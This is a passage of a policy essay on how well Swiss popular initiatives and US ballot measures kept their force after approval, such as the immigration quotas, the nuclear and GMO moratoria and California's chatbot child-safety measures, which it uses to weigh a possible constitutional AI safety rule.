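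Nearly all of the demands survived the move. Some details are weaker than campaigners wanted, and companies may still compensate new managers for benefits they lost by leaving a previous job. The initiative did not cap pay. Its article allows large salaries if shareholders approve them, so such salaries are not evidence that parliament weakened it.

In *Die vorläufige bundesrechtliche Umsetzung eidgenössischer Volksinitiativen auf dem Verordnungsweg*, Wyss agrees that provisional ordinances like this one speed up implementation, but objects that they make the Federal Council a substitute legislator and weaken the rights of the people and the cantons, who cannot demand a referendum on an ordinance. The paper discusses four accepted initiatives that required the government to act before parliament did, including those on second homes and mass immigration.

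### Immigration: quotas become a notice to job centres

The mass immigration initiative is the strongest evidence against relying on constitutional text. Voters accepted it on 9 February 2014, with 50.3% in favour. It required Switzerland to restrict residence permits through "annual quantitative limits and quotas" and to give Swiss citizens priority for jobs. The authorities had three years to renegotiate any treaties that conflicted with it. If no implementing law was in force by then, the Federal Council had to implement the initiative by ordinance. Tschentscher and Minder published a first legal analysis soon after the vote.

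The text set no number for the quotas, and it conflicted with the agreement on the free movement of persons, which gives EU citizens the right to live and work in Switzerland. That agreement belongs to the same package of seven as the land transport agreement, and if Switzerland ended one, the other six would lapse too. The EU refused to negotiate about quotas.

Kley, a leading constitutional scholar, had classed the initiative among texts precise enough for courts to apply directly. In November 2015 the Federal Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion and added that the free movement agreement took precedence. A campaign therefore should not assume that judges will find its wording as clear as the campaign does.

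Parliament passed its law on 16 December 2016, less than two months before the three-year deadline, and included no quotas for EU citizens. Since July 2018, employers have had to report vacancies in occupations with high unemployment to the public job centres, and they may not advertise these jobs elsewhere for the first five working days. The threshold was 8% unemployment at first and has been 5% since 2020. Registered jobseekers can therefore apply first, but employers can still hire anyone from the EU.

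The fallback clause had worked well for executive pay but had little effect here. Parliament passed a weak law just before the deadline, which removed the condition that would have forced the government to act. The Swiss People's Party, which had launched the initiative, called the law a breach of the constitution but did not seek a referendum against it. If the party had blocked the law, it would have lost even the reporting duty and could only have hoped that the Federal Council would impose quotas the Council plainly did not want.

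The article is still in the constitution. In 2015, opponents submitted an initiative to delete it. They withdrew the initiative two years later because the mild law had made deletion less urgent and a double majority would have been hard to win.

### Tobacco advertising: late but mostly intact

On 13 February 2022, almost 57% of voters accepted an initiative banning tobacco advertising that "reaches children and young people". The text gave parliament three years to pass a law but named no other authority to act if parliament was late.

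Parliament missed the February 2025 deadline for passing a law. The two chambers had disagreed about how far the ban should go, and in 2024 the National Council rejected an entire draft because some members thought it too strict and others too weak. The chambers settled their differences on 4 June 2025. That day the initiative's committee said in Trägerverein «Kinder ohne Tabak»'s *Parlament setzt die Volksinitiative «Kinder ohne Tabak» um* (2025) that parliament had not fully met the constitutional mandate on every point, but it credited a centre-left majority with workable compromises it could accept.

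The new rules tighten the Tobacco Products Act, which took effect in October 2024 with some advertising limits and a ban on sales to minors. The government then drafted the ordinance with the details, and the doctors' association FMH welcomed it as completing the voters' mandate. According to save.ch's *Tobacco and nicotine*, the new rules are due to take effect at the start of 2027. Nearly five years after the vote, tobacco companies can still use some kinds of advertising that voters wanted to ban.

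A committee's approval is useful evidence that the ban is complete, because campaigners have little reason to flatter parliament. It isn't proof, because they may have preferred an imperfect law in 2027 to another round of debate.

### Do precise bans last longer?

The table compares the six texts. The last column is a judgement about how much of the central demand the law meets in 2026, and others might rate a case somewhat higher or lower.

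| Text | Precision | Directly applicable? | Deadline | Conflict with a treaty? | How much survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moors, 1987 | High: a ban with listed exceptions | Largely | None for the statute | No | Most; milder rule for the wider landscapes |
| Alpine freight, 1994 | High: all transit freight by rail | Not in practice | 10 years, missed | Yes, with a treaty signed after the vote | Less than half |
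| Second homes, 2012 | High: a limit of 20% | Yes, in part | 2 years, then an ordinance | No | Most of the limit on new homes; growing exceptions for old ones |
| Executive pay, 2013 | High: listed duties, bans and penalties | No, it needed an ordinance | 1 year for the ordinance, met | No | Nearly all |
| Mass immigration, 2014 | Low: quotas without numbers | No | 3 years, met with a weak law | Yes, with an existing treaty | Little |
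| Tobacco advertising, 2022 | Medium: a broad ban for parliament to define | No | 3 years, missed | No | Most, once the new rules take effect |

A precise ban may survive better than an instruction to legislate. The initiatives on moors and second homes, which were bans, fit this hypothesis well. So does the mass immigration initiative, an instruction that parliament weakened. The executive pay initiative partly fits, because it relied on others to write the rules but was so detailed that they had little left to decide.

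The initiatives on Alpine freight and tobacco don't fit the pattern of parliament implementing clearer demands more fully. The Alpine freight demand was about as clear as it could be, and it still failed. Parliament met most of the tobacco demand even though it had to define the ban itself.

Across the six cases, conflict with a treaty predicts how much force an initiative kept better than the precision of its text does. The two initiatives that conflicted with EU agreements lost much or most of their force, while the other four kept most of theirs. But these two are hardly independent observations, since both agreements come from the same 1999 package. Treaty conflict also doesn't explain price monitoring, where parliament exempted mortgage interest though no treaty required it, which suggests that domestic interests can be enough to weaken a text.

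An AI article could conflict with the same package. One of the seven agreements provides for mutual recognition of product tests, so that manufacturers need not have the same machine tested twice. A Swiss duty to retest AI built into products that the EU has already approved might conflict with that agreement. A ban on training dangerous models on Swiss territory would be much less likely to do so, because it would restrict an activity in Switzerland and not the sale of foreign goods.

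Precision alone is not enough, because, as Kley points out, a text is directly applicable only if it fits into an existing system of laws and responsible authorities. In 2012 every commune already had an office that issued building permits, and courts already heard appeals against those permits. No Swiss authority issues permits for AI models, so even a precise duty to have them tested could have no effect until parliament or the government set up a body to do the testing.

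Deadlines alone made less difference than one might expect. Parliament missed the tobacco deadline without legal consequence. The executive pay deadline worked because it bound a government that could act alone, and because the text left the government little to decide. The mass immigration initiative also had a fallback, but parliament could disable it with almost any law. A safer clause for AI would keep the government's rules in force until parliament passed a law containing named duties. Parliament could still pass a law that fell short, but would find it harder to present that law as sufficient.

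Six cases can't prove any of this. They are a small share of the initiatives that voters have accepted, and most became well known because people fought over them, so initiatives that succeeded without controversy are easy to overlook. The cases also differ in more than their wording. The executive pay initiative won 68% of the vote and the mass immigration initiative 50.3%, so parliament may have been responding to the size of the majority as much as to the text.

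They also leave out a text that voters themselves later weakened. In 1920 voters accepted an initiative with a fairly clear ban on casinos. Eight years later they accepted another initiative, which Rohner lists as the work of tourism associations and casino companies, that allowed gambling in spa resorts again. A well-funded industry can use the popular initiative too, and AI companies have far more money than the resorts of the 1920s had.

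### Parliament's side, and the vote of 2020

Parliament's defenders say that much of what campaigners call dilution is unavoidable interpretation. Swissinfo's *How to implement successful people's initiatives* explains that parliament has to make an initiative workable where its text is unclear or contradicts other constitutional articles. Koller (2015), in *Wunsch und Wirklichkeit im Umgang mit Volksinitiativen*, adds that reading an initiative consistently with treaties and the rest of the constitution necessarily cuts back some of its drafters' aims. *Volksinitiativen Bausatz für eine Reform* (2017) says that citizens have been submitting initiatives that conflict with treaties or basic rights since the late nineteenth century, and that the only new development is that voters accept them.

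Bühlmann argues that a vote doesn't settle a question for good. In this view, an accepted initiative is a proposal that carries a stronger obligation, and the implementing law is the next step in a continuing negotiation. People vote yes for different reasons, so somebody has to weigh them against each other and against the concerns of the minority. Bühlmann thinks parliament is better suited to this than the initiative's committee or a panel of lawyers, because it represents more or less the whole population. Opponents can still challenge the implementing law in a referendum.

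Kley would answer that this defeats the purpose of the fully drafted initiative. If parliament may treat an exact text as a suggestion, the draft becomes a general proposal and citizens lose the right to choose the words. In 1890 Theodor Wirz, speaking for the Council of States' committee, defended the drafted form for the same reason, warning that clever editing could turn a vague request into anything.

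Bühlmann's argument is convincing for texts that leave real questions open, such as when an advertisement "reaches" a child, but much weaker for a demand like annual quotas. Parliament left quotas out of the immigration law rather than interpreting them, because it judged the agreements with the EU to be more important. That may have been the right decision for the country, but it went against the text.

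The Swiss People's Party later gave voters a chance to insist by launching another initiative. It would have required the government to negotiate an end to free movement with the EU within a year, or to terminate the agreement if that failed. On 27 September 2020, 61.7% of voters rejected it. Two years earlier, about two-thirds had rejected an initiative that would have placed the constitution above most treaties.

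These votes are the best evidence in parliament's favor. When voters had to choose openly between strict immigration limits and the treaties, a clear majority kept the treaties, as parliament had done in 2016. But the votes don't show that voters approved of the reporting duty. The 2020 text would have ended the agreement, whereas in 2014 voters had asked for quotas and new negotiations. Some people may have wanted quotas, but not if that meant losing all seven agreements.

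The sequence would be difficult for an AI safety campaign. Suppose voters accept a strict testing duty, the EU objects, and parliament replaces it with a duty to publish a safety report. The campaign could demand a new vote on the original duty, but by then opponents could cite the cost in lost trade, while the harm the testing was meant to prevent might still not have happened.

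## How long did limits on nuclear power and genetic engineering last?

Swiss voters have twice written a temporary ban on a powerful technology into the constitution. In 1990 they banned new nuclear power plants for ten years, and in 2005 they banned genetically modified plants and animals from Swiss farming for five. Both bans stayed in force for their full term and then expired, as their text provided.

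Parliament then extended the farming moratorium by ordinary statute until the end of 2025, which made the statutory version three times as long as the constitutional one. This doesn't fit the idea that constitutional rules outlast statutes. A statutory ban on new nuclear plants is less secure. Parliament has voted to lift it, and the people will decide on 28 February 2027.

### Nuclear power

| Vote | Proposal | Legal level | Yes share | Cantonal votes (of 23) | Result |
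|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1979 | More popular control over nuclear plants | Constitution | 48.8% | 9 | Rejected |
| May 1979 | Stricter licensing of nuclear plants | Statute | 68.9% | Not needed | Accepted |
| September 1984 | No new plants | Constitution | 45.0% | 6 | Rejected |
| September 1990 | Ten-year moratorium on new plants | Constitution | 54.5% | 19.5 | Accepted |
| September 1990 | Phase-out | Constitution | 47.1% | 7 | Rejected |
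| May 2003 | Longer moratorium ("Moratorium Plus") | Constitution | 41.6% | 1 | Rejected |
| May 2003 | Phase-out | Constitution | 33.7% | 0.5 | Rejected |
| November 2016 | Phase-out with fixed closing dates | Constitution | 45.8% | 5 | Rejected |
| May 2017 | Energy Act, including a ban on new plants | Statute | 58.2% | Not needed | Accepted |
| February 2027 | Lifting the ban | Statute | – | Not needed | Pending |

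The 1990 moratorium was easy to obey. It barred the authorities from licensing new nuclear plants for ten years, which required no implementing law or new office. When Switzerland replaced its constitution in 1999, the new text repeated the ban and gave its exact end date, 23 September 2000. But few people were trying to build a plant in the 1990s, and parliament had already given up the most disputed project, at Kaiseraugst near Basel. Those ten years therefore provide little evidence of how well the text would have withstood pressure from a determined industry.

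Voters rejected Moratorium Plus, which proposed a longer ban, more than two and a half years after the first moratorium had ended, so even a yes vote would have left a gap. The proposal would also have put conditions on existing plants, so the drop in the yes vote from 54.5% to 41.6% probably overstates how much support a simple ban had lost.

For the next 17 years Switzerland had no ban on new plants. In 2008 power companies applied for permission to build three. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the Federal Council suspended those applications and decided to phase out nuclear power.

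The Greens wanted that exit in the constitution, with a maximum life of 45 years for existing reactors. Their initiative failed in November 2016. Six months later voters accepted the Energy Act, which banned new plants but let the old ones run for as long as the supervisory authority considered them safe. In 1979, too, an initiative had narrowly failed and a milder statute had passed easily three months later. Both times, the limit voters accepted was in a statute, which parliament could later change.

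The act that 58.2% of voters approved in 2017 also increased support for renewable energy, so the result doesn't measure approval of the ban alone. The votes do show a preference for keeping working plants open, since voters rejected every proposal to close them. They also twice accepted a stop to new plants.

### Parliament votes to lift the ban

The statutory ban is one sentence in Article 12a of the Nuclear Energy Act, which forbids granting the general licence that any new nuclear power plant needs. Parliament's bill deletes that sentence and a second provision that forbids such licences for changes to existing plants.

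The repeal began with a popular initiative, "Electricity for everyone at all times (Stop blackouts)", which a committee submitted in February 2024 with 125,830 valid signatures. Its text would allow all climate-friendly ways of generating electricity, but it doesn't mention nuclear power. UVEK's *Indirekter Gegenvorschlag (Änderung des Kernenergiegesetzes)* (2024), a report from the energy ministry, pointed out that parliament would still have to amend the Nuclear Energy Act if voters accepted the initiative. Switzerland has no constitutional court, so parliament and possibly the voters would have the last word on what the text meant. People who want to remove a statutory safety rule by initiative therefore depend on parliament too.

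The Federal Council opposed the initiative but offered the repeal as an indirect counter-proposal. It argued that conditions had changed since 2017. Switzerland had committed to net-zero emissions by 2050, which made new gas plants unattractive, while population growth and the switch to electric cars and heating would increase demand for power. Russia's war against Ukraine had made energy supplies less certain. UVEK said renewables remained the first priority, but that objections and technical hurdles were delaying many projects for years.

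These are serious reasons, and a rule that nobody could revisit in light of them would be a poor one. Opponents of new plants have serious reasons too. A press release from their campaign, Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), argues that the public would have to pay for the plants, which would also increase dependence on imported uranium.

The bill nearly failed in parliament. The Council of States backed it by 26 votes to 12 on 11 March 2026, as economiesuisse's *Fakten schlagen Polemik* (2026) reports. On 15 June the National Council sent it back, because a majority first wanted to know how new plants would be financed. Nuklearforum Schweiz, an industry association, called this condition incomprehensible in *Nuklearforum bedauert Rückweisung des Gegenvorschlags* (2026). The next day the Council of States refused to send the bill back, and on 18 June the National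 Council narrowly reversed its decision. Bulleri's *Nationalrat kippt bei AKW-Debatte* attributes the reversal partly to pressure from the Swiss People's Party on a single dissenter.

Parliament chose to delete the ban rather than adopt a compromise. Nationalrat's *«Jederzeit Strom für alle (Blackout stoppen)». Volksinitiative und indirekter Gegenentwurf* (2026), which sets out the rival versions of the bill, includes a minority proposal to keep the ban until the end of 2035. After that, the government could license a plant only if a report showed that the country's electricity supply could not do without one. Another minority wanted to allow only fourth-generation reactors whose waste would fall below the legal radioactivity limits within 500 years.

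The anti-nuclear group Fokus Anti-Atom objected in its *Stellungnahme zum indirekten Gegenvorschlag (Änderung des Kernenergiegesetzes)* (2025) that the statutory route would bypass a popular vote. The optional referendum has since dealt with that objection. The Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, the women's section of the Centre party and several environmental groups needed 50,000 signatures by 8 October 2026 and handed in 131,793.

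Because the ban is in a statute, repealing it in February's vote will require a majority of voters but not of cantons. That difference matters only if voters approve the repeal fairly narrowly, but constitutional text might also have discouraged parliament from attempting the repeal. According to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026), the government rejected the initiative's approach because it involved amending the constitution. Changing the statute was easier.

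SRF's *Breites Bündnis lanciert Referendum gegen den Bau neuer AKW* reports that the initiative committee withdrew its text only conditionally. A no vote in February would therefore revive the initiative, and defenders of the ban might have to win a second vote.

The outcome looks open. The Centre party was split in November 2026, according to *AKW-Verbot aufheben?* (Müller, 2026). If the repeal passes, the statutory ban, which took effect in January 2018, will have lasted a little over nine years, almost as long as the constitutional moratorium.

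### Genetic engineering

| Vote or decision | Rule or proposal | Legal level | Yes share | Cantonal votes (of 23) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | Article on reproductive medicine and gene technology | Constitution | 73.8% | 22 | Accepted |
| June 1998 | Gene-protection initiative | Constitution | 33.3% | 0 | Rejected |
| November 2004 | Act allowing research on embryonic stem cells | Statute | 66.4% | Not needed | Accepted |
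| November 2005 | Five-year moratorium in farming | Constitution | 55.7% | 23 | Accepted |
| From 2010 | Extensions of the moratorium | Statute | No popular vote | – | In force to the end of 2025, before any later extension |
| June 2015 | Looser limit on creating embryos | Constitution | 61.9% | 18.5 | Accepted |
| June 2016 | Act allowing genetic tests on embryos | Statute | 62.4% | Not needed | Accepted |

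The 1992 article was parliament's direct counter-proposal to an initiative, which the initiative's committee then withdrew. Its contents are now in Articles 119 and 120 of the constitution. Article 119, on humans, contains outright bans, while Article 120, on animals and plants, mostly requires the Confederation to legislate and to take into account factors such as safety and the dignity of living beings.

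The ban in Article 119 on changing the genetic material of human embryos and reproductive cells is probably the best Swiss example of a lasting limit on a technology. It has been in the constitution since 1992. Because the wording covers any method, nobody had to amend the article when researchers developed CRISPR, a much easier way of editing genes, two decades later.

Another limit in the same article lasted only 23 years. It allowed doctors to create only as many embryos outside the body as they could implant immediately, which hindered testing embryos for hereditary diseases. In 2015 the people and the cantons loosened this limit, and a year later voters accepted the statute that allowed the tests. The requirement for a double majority can hold up a change that divides the country, but this change had clear support in most cantons.

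Campaigners won the farming moratorium after narrowing their demands. The gene-protection initiative of 1998 would have banned genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment and patents on them, and every canton rejected it. Seven years later, every canton approved an initiative that banned genetically modified organisms only in farming, for five years, and did not restrict research.

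Parliament had recommended rejecting the five-year moratorium, but when it expired in 2010, parliament wrote the same moratorium into the Gene Technology Act and then repeatedly extended it. Nobody forced a popular vote on any of the extensions.

### The dispute over new breeding techniques

The moratorium dates from a time when genetic modification usually meant inserting foreign genes. Newer techniques can make small, targeted changes to a plant's own DNA. Supporters say the results can resemble ordinary breeding and should face lighter rules. Critics say they are still genetic engineering and can go wrong in ways only a risk assessment would reveal.

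Parliament tried to satisfy both sides by extending the moratorium to the end of 2025 while telling the Federal Council to draft looser rules for the new techniques. The draft was due by mid-2024 but came late, according to *Schweiz* (2024), an article by Infodienst Gentechnik, a German news service critical of genetic engineering. In September 2024 the government announced a separate law for what it called "new breeding methods". Opponents objected to the name because a technique that doesn't count as genetic engineering might escape the rules on genetic engineering.

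The government wanted to avoid trade barriers with the EU, which was planning lighter rules. In 2026 the European Parliament decided to treat some of the new plants like conventional ones, and Schuller, in *Gentech*, describes both Swiss camps as calling for action. As with immigration, an EU decision has increased the pressure on a Swiss rule, but this time no treaty directly contradicts the rule.

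Opponents answered in September 2024 with the food-protection initiative, which would write the stricter rules into Article 120. Products of the new techniques would need authorisation after a risk assessment, and sellers would have to label them. The Confederation would have to ensure that farming without genetic engineering remains possible, and those who put modified organisms on the market would pay to keep the two kinds of farming separate. Patents could not cover conventionally bred plants and animals.

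Most of what the campaigners propose is already in the Gene Technology Act. They want to put it in the constitution before parliament can loosen it. An AI safety campaign would be doing much the same if Switzerland had an AI safety statute. Infodienst Gentechnik expects that parliament could then no longer make special rules for the new techniques just by amending a law. That is too confident, because Article 190 would still require the courts to apply such a law.

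The initiative's transitional clause may be the more useful part. It bans putting genetically modified organisms on the market for farming, gardening or forestry at least until the implementing rules are in force. Delaying those rules would therefore keep the strictest limits in place, whereas delay on tobacco advertising left the old rules in force. The words "at least" would also let parliament extend the ban.

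In September 2024 a commission of the National Council also proposed extending the moratorium to the end of 2027, because the government's bill was late. Martin Bossard, who co-chairs the association behind the initiative, called this a political sleeping pill and warned that a special law would soon present farmers and consumers with a done deal.

### Legal level or public support?

The farming moratorium lasted even though it was only a statute, which suggests that legal level was not the most important factor. It had an end date and would have lapsed if parliament had done nothing, but a majority voted to extend it every few years. These votes are better evidence of lasting support than the survival of a permanent ban, which may stay in force only because nobody has bothered to repeal it.

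Still, a statute probably could not have done what the constitutional moratorium did. Parliament opposed the farming moratorium in 2005, so without the initiative there might have been nothing to renew. Parliament could not delete it for five years, which gave farmers and retailers time to adapt to doing without modified crops. Members of parliament also learned what their voters thought, because every canton voted yes. It's hard to separate these effects, but the initiative clearly mattered more at the start than later.

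Constitutional status could not make up for a lack of support for limits on nuclear power. The 1990 moratorium ended on schedule, and when supporters tried to extend it in 2003, they won only one canton. If the original text had had no end date, opponents would have needed a double majority to remove it, and judging by the 2003 result, they might well have got one. This is only a guess, because people don't always vote to repeal what they would refuse to introduce.

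The 2015 change to the embryo rule also fits this pattern. No constitutional limit in these cases lasted long once a clear majority wanted it gone. Whether a limit is in the constitution or in ordinary law seems to matter most when parliament favors a technology more than the public does, or when the public is closely divided. The February vote could be an example of either, and the requirement for a cantonal majority will not protect the limit in that vote.

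Another, simpler explanation for how long some of these rules lasted is that they forced few people to stop what they were doing, so few people opposed them. According to Nein zu neuen AKW, the head of production at the power company BKW said in October 2026 that new nuclear plants were unrealistic in Switzerland under present conditions. No Swiss farmer had to give up an established modified crop in 2005.

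### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI provokes similar arguments to nuclear power and genetic engineering. People disagree about severe harms that may never happen, companies warn of falling behind, and a foreign regulator's decision can change the debate at home. Swiss voters were more willing to stop future nuclear plants than to close existing ones, and they preferred a short moratorium on genetic engineering in farming to a broad permanent ban. So a constitutional article restricting more dangerous future models would probably do better with voters than one that took away tools they already use.

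An AI moratorium would face much stronger opposition from its first day than limits on nuclear power did, because AI companies badly want to train and release stronger models, while power companies have little interest in building new reactors. Supporters of the moratorium could not rely on public habit to keep it in place, so they would need the legal protection more than the opponents of nuclear power did.

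AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power estimate that a new Swiss plant would take at least 20 years to produce electricity. If voters lift the ban in February and later regret it, they will have plenty of time to restore it. From the opponents' point of view, the 17 years without a ban after 2000 did no harm, since nobody built a new plant. A developer can train and release a new AI model within months and can't reliably recall it, so even a short gap between one AI rule expiring and the next taking effect could defeat the rule's purpose.

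Rapid technical change also makes definitions harder to write. The ban on altering human embryos has lasted because it describes a result rather than a technique. But new techniques raised doubts about what counted as genetic engineering under the farming rules. A ban on AI models above a certain size could face a similar problem if developers learned to build smaller models that were just as dangerous.

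The nuclear ban takes almost no effort to enforce. Switzerland has four working reactors at three sites, and nobody could build a fifth in secret or run it without a licence. Modified seeds are harder to control, especially if the new techniques leave few traces, and Switzerland still had to work out reliable detection methods in 2024. AI is harder still, because inspectors can easily see a large data centre but can't tell from the outside whether it is training a dangerous model or running ordinary business software. A rule like the one from 1990, which only told officials not to issue licences, would achieve nothing for AI because developers don't need a licence.

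A Swiss ban would also not keep foreign AI out. The nuclear moratorium kept new reactors out of Switzerland, though it could not protect the country from an accident at a French plant near the border. But someone in Zurich can use an AI model trained in California, or download one and run it at home. Swiss law can forbid companies to train dangerous models in Switzerland or offer them there, and it can punish companies that have staff or assets in the country. Even a constitutional article that parliament could not weaken would have little practical effect on a developer with neither.

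## What do American ballot measures show?

Americans can't propose federal laws, but many states let citizens write state laws by initiative. Some of these states protect even ordinary statutes from the legislature if voters approved them, which Switzerland has no way to do. Their courts strike down later laws that violate this protection. In 2026 California came close to voting on an AI measure of this kind, whose text OpenAI had helped negotiate.

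### From free rewriting to a popular vote

The American measure most similar to the Swiss initiative is the initiated constitutional amendment, which roughly a third of the states allow. The legislature can't change such an amendment without another popular vote. In most of these states, a simple majority of voters can adopt or delete one, with no equivalent of Switzerland's additional requirement for a majority of cantons.

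Citizens can also propose ordinary statutes in 21 states, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. States differ in how well they protect these statutes.

| Form | What it takes for the legislature to weaken it |
|---|---|
| Initiated constitutional amendment | A new vote of the people |
| Initiated statute in California, by default | A majority in each chamber and a vote of the people |
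| Initiated statute in Arizona | Three-quarters of each chamber, and the change must further the measure's purpose |
| Initiated statute in Missouri | A majority in each chamber |

Drafters of a California initiative can override the state's default rule by letting the legislature amend the initiative without voter approval, on conditions they set, such as a two-thirds vote.

Arizona's rule comes from the Voter Protection Act, a constitutional amendment that voters adopted in 1998 after the legislature blocked a medical marijuana initiative. It bars the legislature from repealing an initiated statute at all. In 2009 the Arizona Supreme Court applied it to money, stopping lawmakers from taking about $7 million in interest from a fund that voters had created for early childhood programmes. Swiss constitutional text gives little protection against this kind of financial weakening, because parliament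 controls the budget.

A rule that amendments must further a measure's purposes can also protect its scope. Proposition 103, which California voters approved in 1988, required insurers to get approval for their rates and let the legislature amend the measure only to further its purposes. Lawmakers later exempted companies that sell surety bonds. In *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the state supreme court struck down the exemption because removing a group of insurers from the measure did not further its purposes. A Swiss court would have to apply a similar exemption if it were in a federal statute.

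Missouri's constitution has no such rule, so legislators can repeal a voter-initiated statute as they would any other. In November 2024 almost 58% of the state's voters approved Proposition A, which raised the minimum wage and required employers to provide paid sick leave. Workers began to earn the leave in May 2025. In July the governor signed a law repealing the leave requirement, which had ended by the end of August. Supporters therefore could not ask a court to restore the leave on the ground that voters had approved it.

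Utah's legislature also seemed free to rewrite initiatives. In 2018 voters narrowly approved Proposition 4, which created an independent commission for drawing electoral districts and banned maps that unduly favoured a party. Two years later the legislature replaced it with a law that made the commission purely advisory. The Utah Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that the legislature may impair an initiative that reforms the government only if it has a compelling reason and does no more than necessary. Lawmakers tried to overturn the ruling with a constitutional amendment, but the courts voided that vote because the ballot wording was misleading. The ruling would probably not protect an AI safety measure, because such a measure regulates companies rather than reforming the government.

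### Two rival chatbot measures

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, which required operators of companion chatbots (those built to sustain a relationship with the user) to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to remind minors that they were talking to a machine. He vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations.

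Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group that had sponsored the vetoed bill, filed a ballot initiative with similar demands on 22 October. It would have banned minors from using certain chatbots and set damages for harm caused by chatbots or social media. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed its own initiative on 5 December. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers state politics, reported that OpenAI's initiative largely reflected existing law. Each measure provided that if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect.

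OpenAI's proposal could therefore have defeated the stricter measure even if a majority had approved both. It would also have made existing law harder to improve. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, objected that the company had copied the bill's language and added a requirement that two-thirds of both chambers approve any further protections. In his office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections and Announces Legislation*, he called SB 243 a first step that was always meant to lead to more.

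OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced on 9 January 2026 that they were merging their ballot initiatives. Common Sense Media (2026) said it wrote the combined text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Formally, the text was an amendment to OpenAI's initiative, filed the day before by the lawyer who had submitted the company's first version. It dropped the ban on minors using sexually explicit chatbots and a separate ban on smartphones in schools. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports that it also dropped the right to sue that Common Sense Media's original had given families.

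### What the merged text required

The duties applied to chatbots open to the general public, with exceptions for systems such as voice assistants and tools limited to a narrow topic. Under the text that the California Attorney General published as *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), companies would have had to:

- estimate users' ages and apply protective settings when they could not determine an age
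- assess the risks to children every year, reduce them and publish a safety policy
- respond to signs of suicidal intent, and normally alert a parent whose account was linked to the child's
- take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human or fostering emotional dependence
- offer parental controls, including time limits
- pay for a yearly independent audit and send the report to the attorney general

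The text also banned advertising targeted at children and required parental consent for selling their data. Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information. Families could still sue under other state laws, but only individually.

The filed text would put all this in the Business and Professions Code, which is ordinary state law, rather than in the state constitution. The official title in the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) describes it as an "initiative statute". News reports disagreed on this point. CalMatters and Padilla said the measure would amend the constitution, as did KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. CalMatters also gave the signature requirement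 as 874,641, which is the figure for a constitutional amendment, while a statute needed 546,651.

Section 4(b) allowed the legislature to amend the act by a two-thirds vote of each chamber with the governor's signature, provided that the changes were "consistent with and further the purposes" of the measure. This was stricter than the rule for amending a normal bill but looser than California's default for ballot measures, under which every amendment would have needed a popular vote.

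### Would it have blocked stronger rules?

On 4 February Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), from eight technology and child safety groups, sent legislators their objections to the measure. They argued that it defined "severe harm" too narrowly, as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which left out mental distress. They also objected to the limited fines, the secrecy of the audit reports and the bar on class actions. Finally, they said the text would lock in the law while the technology advanced quickly.

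Some of the criticism overstated the problem. The letter claimed that companies had to alert parents only when certain that a child would suffer severe harm, but the filed text required an alert when an account showed a "material risk" of it. The measure also required steps against content promoting eating disorders, whether or not the content led to physical injury. The objections about enforcement were stronger, because a fine of $1,000 means little to a company of OpenAI's size unless the state counts many violations.

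John Bennett, the letter's first signer, told KQED that lawmakers could not simply revise the measure in a year or two if new dangers appeared, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Padilla had similarly complained about the high bar for revision.

The two-thirds requirement alone might not have stopped much. The Senate voted 39 to 0 for an early version of the bill that became law, and two-thirds would have been 27 votes. Rules to protect children from chatbots are popular with both parties, so a supermajority is within reach. It would be much harder to find one for a costly duty on AI developers that divided the parties.

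The requirement to further the measure's purposes could have caused more trouble. The findings at the start of the act said that California should protect children while "encouraging new innovations" and strengthening its economy. A company could have argued in court that a stricter rule conflicted with those aims, or that letting families sue over the new duties contradicted the act, which reserved enforcement for the attorney general. Judges might have rejected both arguments, but the lawsuits would have taken time.

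The sponsors did not really answer the point about later amendments. Common Sense Media told KQED that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or the legislature passed it. James Steyer, its chief executive, argued that any route was worth trying if it got protections into law. He added that ideally lawmakers would pass similar rules quickly and save the campaign the cost of an initiative. OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke of the need to earn public trust and hoped the measure would become a model for other states.

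A fair defence of the clause is that it made the rules harder to weaken as well as to strengthen. A legislature that wanted to abolish the audits would have needed two-thirds of each chamber, and the *Amwest* ruling suggests that the courts would have struck down the change even with those votes. Whether the clause was good for safety therefore depended on whether future legislators were more likely to strengthen the rules or weaken them. Bennett evidently expected them to strengthen the rules, which was a reasonable expectation in California in early 2026.

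### What the legislature passed instead

The attorney general cleared the measure for signature gathering on 10 February, but it never reached the ballot. Decrypt reported that more than two dozen organisations asked OpenAI to dissolve its campaign committee while lawmakers worked on a bill. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort, and SB 1119 builds on the initiative's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

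Businesses also preferred the legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition letter from April, opposed parts of the bill but welcomed the subject's return to the legislature, where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table". It contrasted this with ballot proposals that would have limited the legislature's role.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the law limits how long minors may use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

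| | Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before offering the system to children, then yearly | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Audit reports | All go to the attorney general | The attorney general can obtain one for cause |
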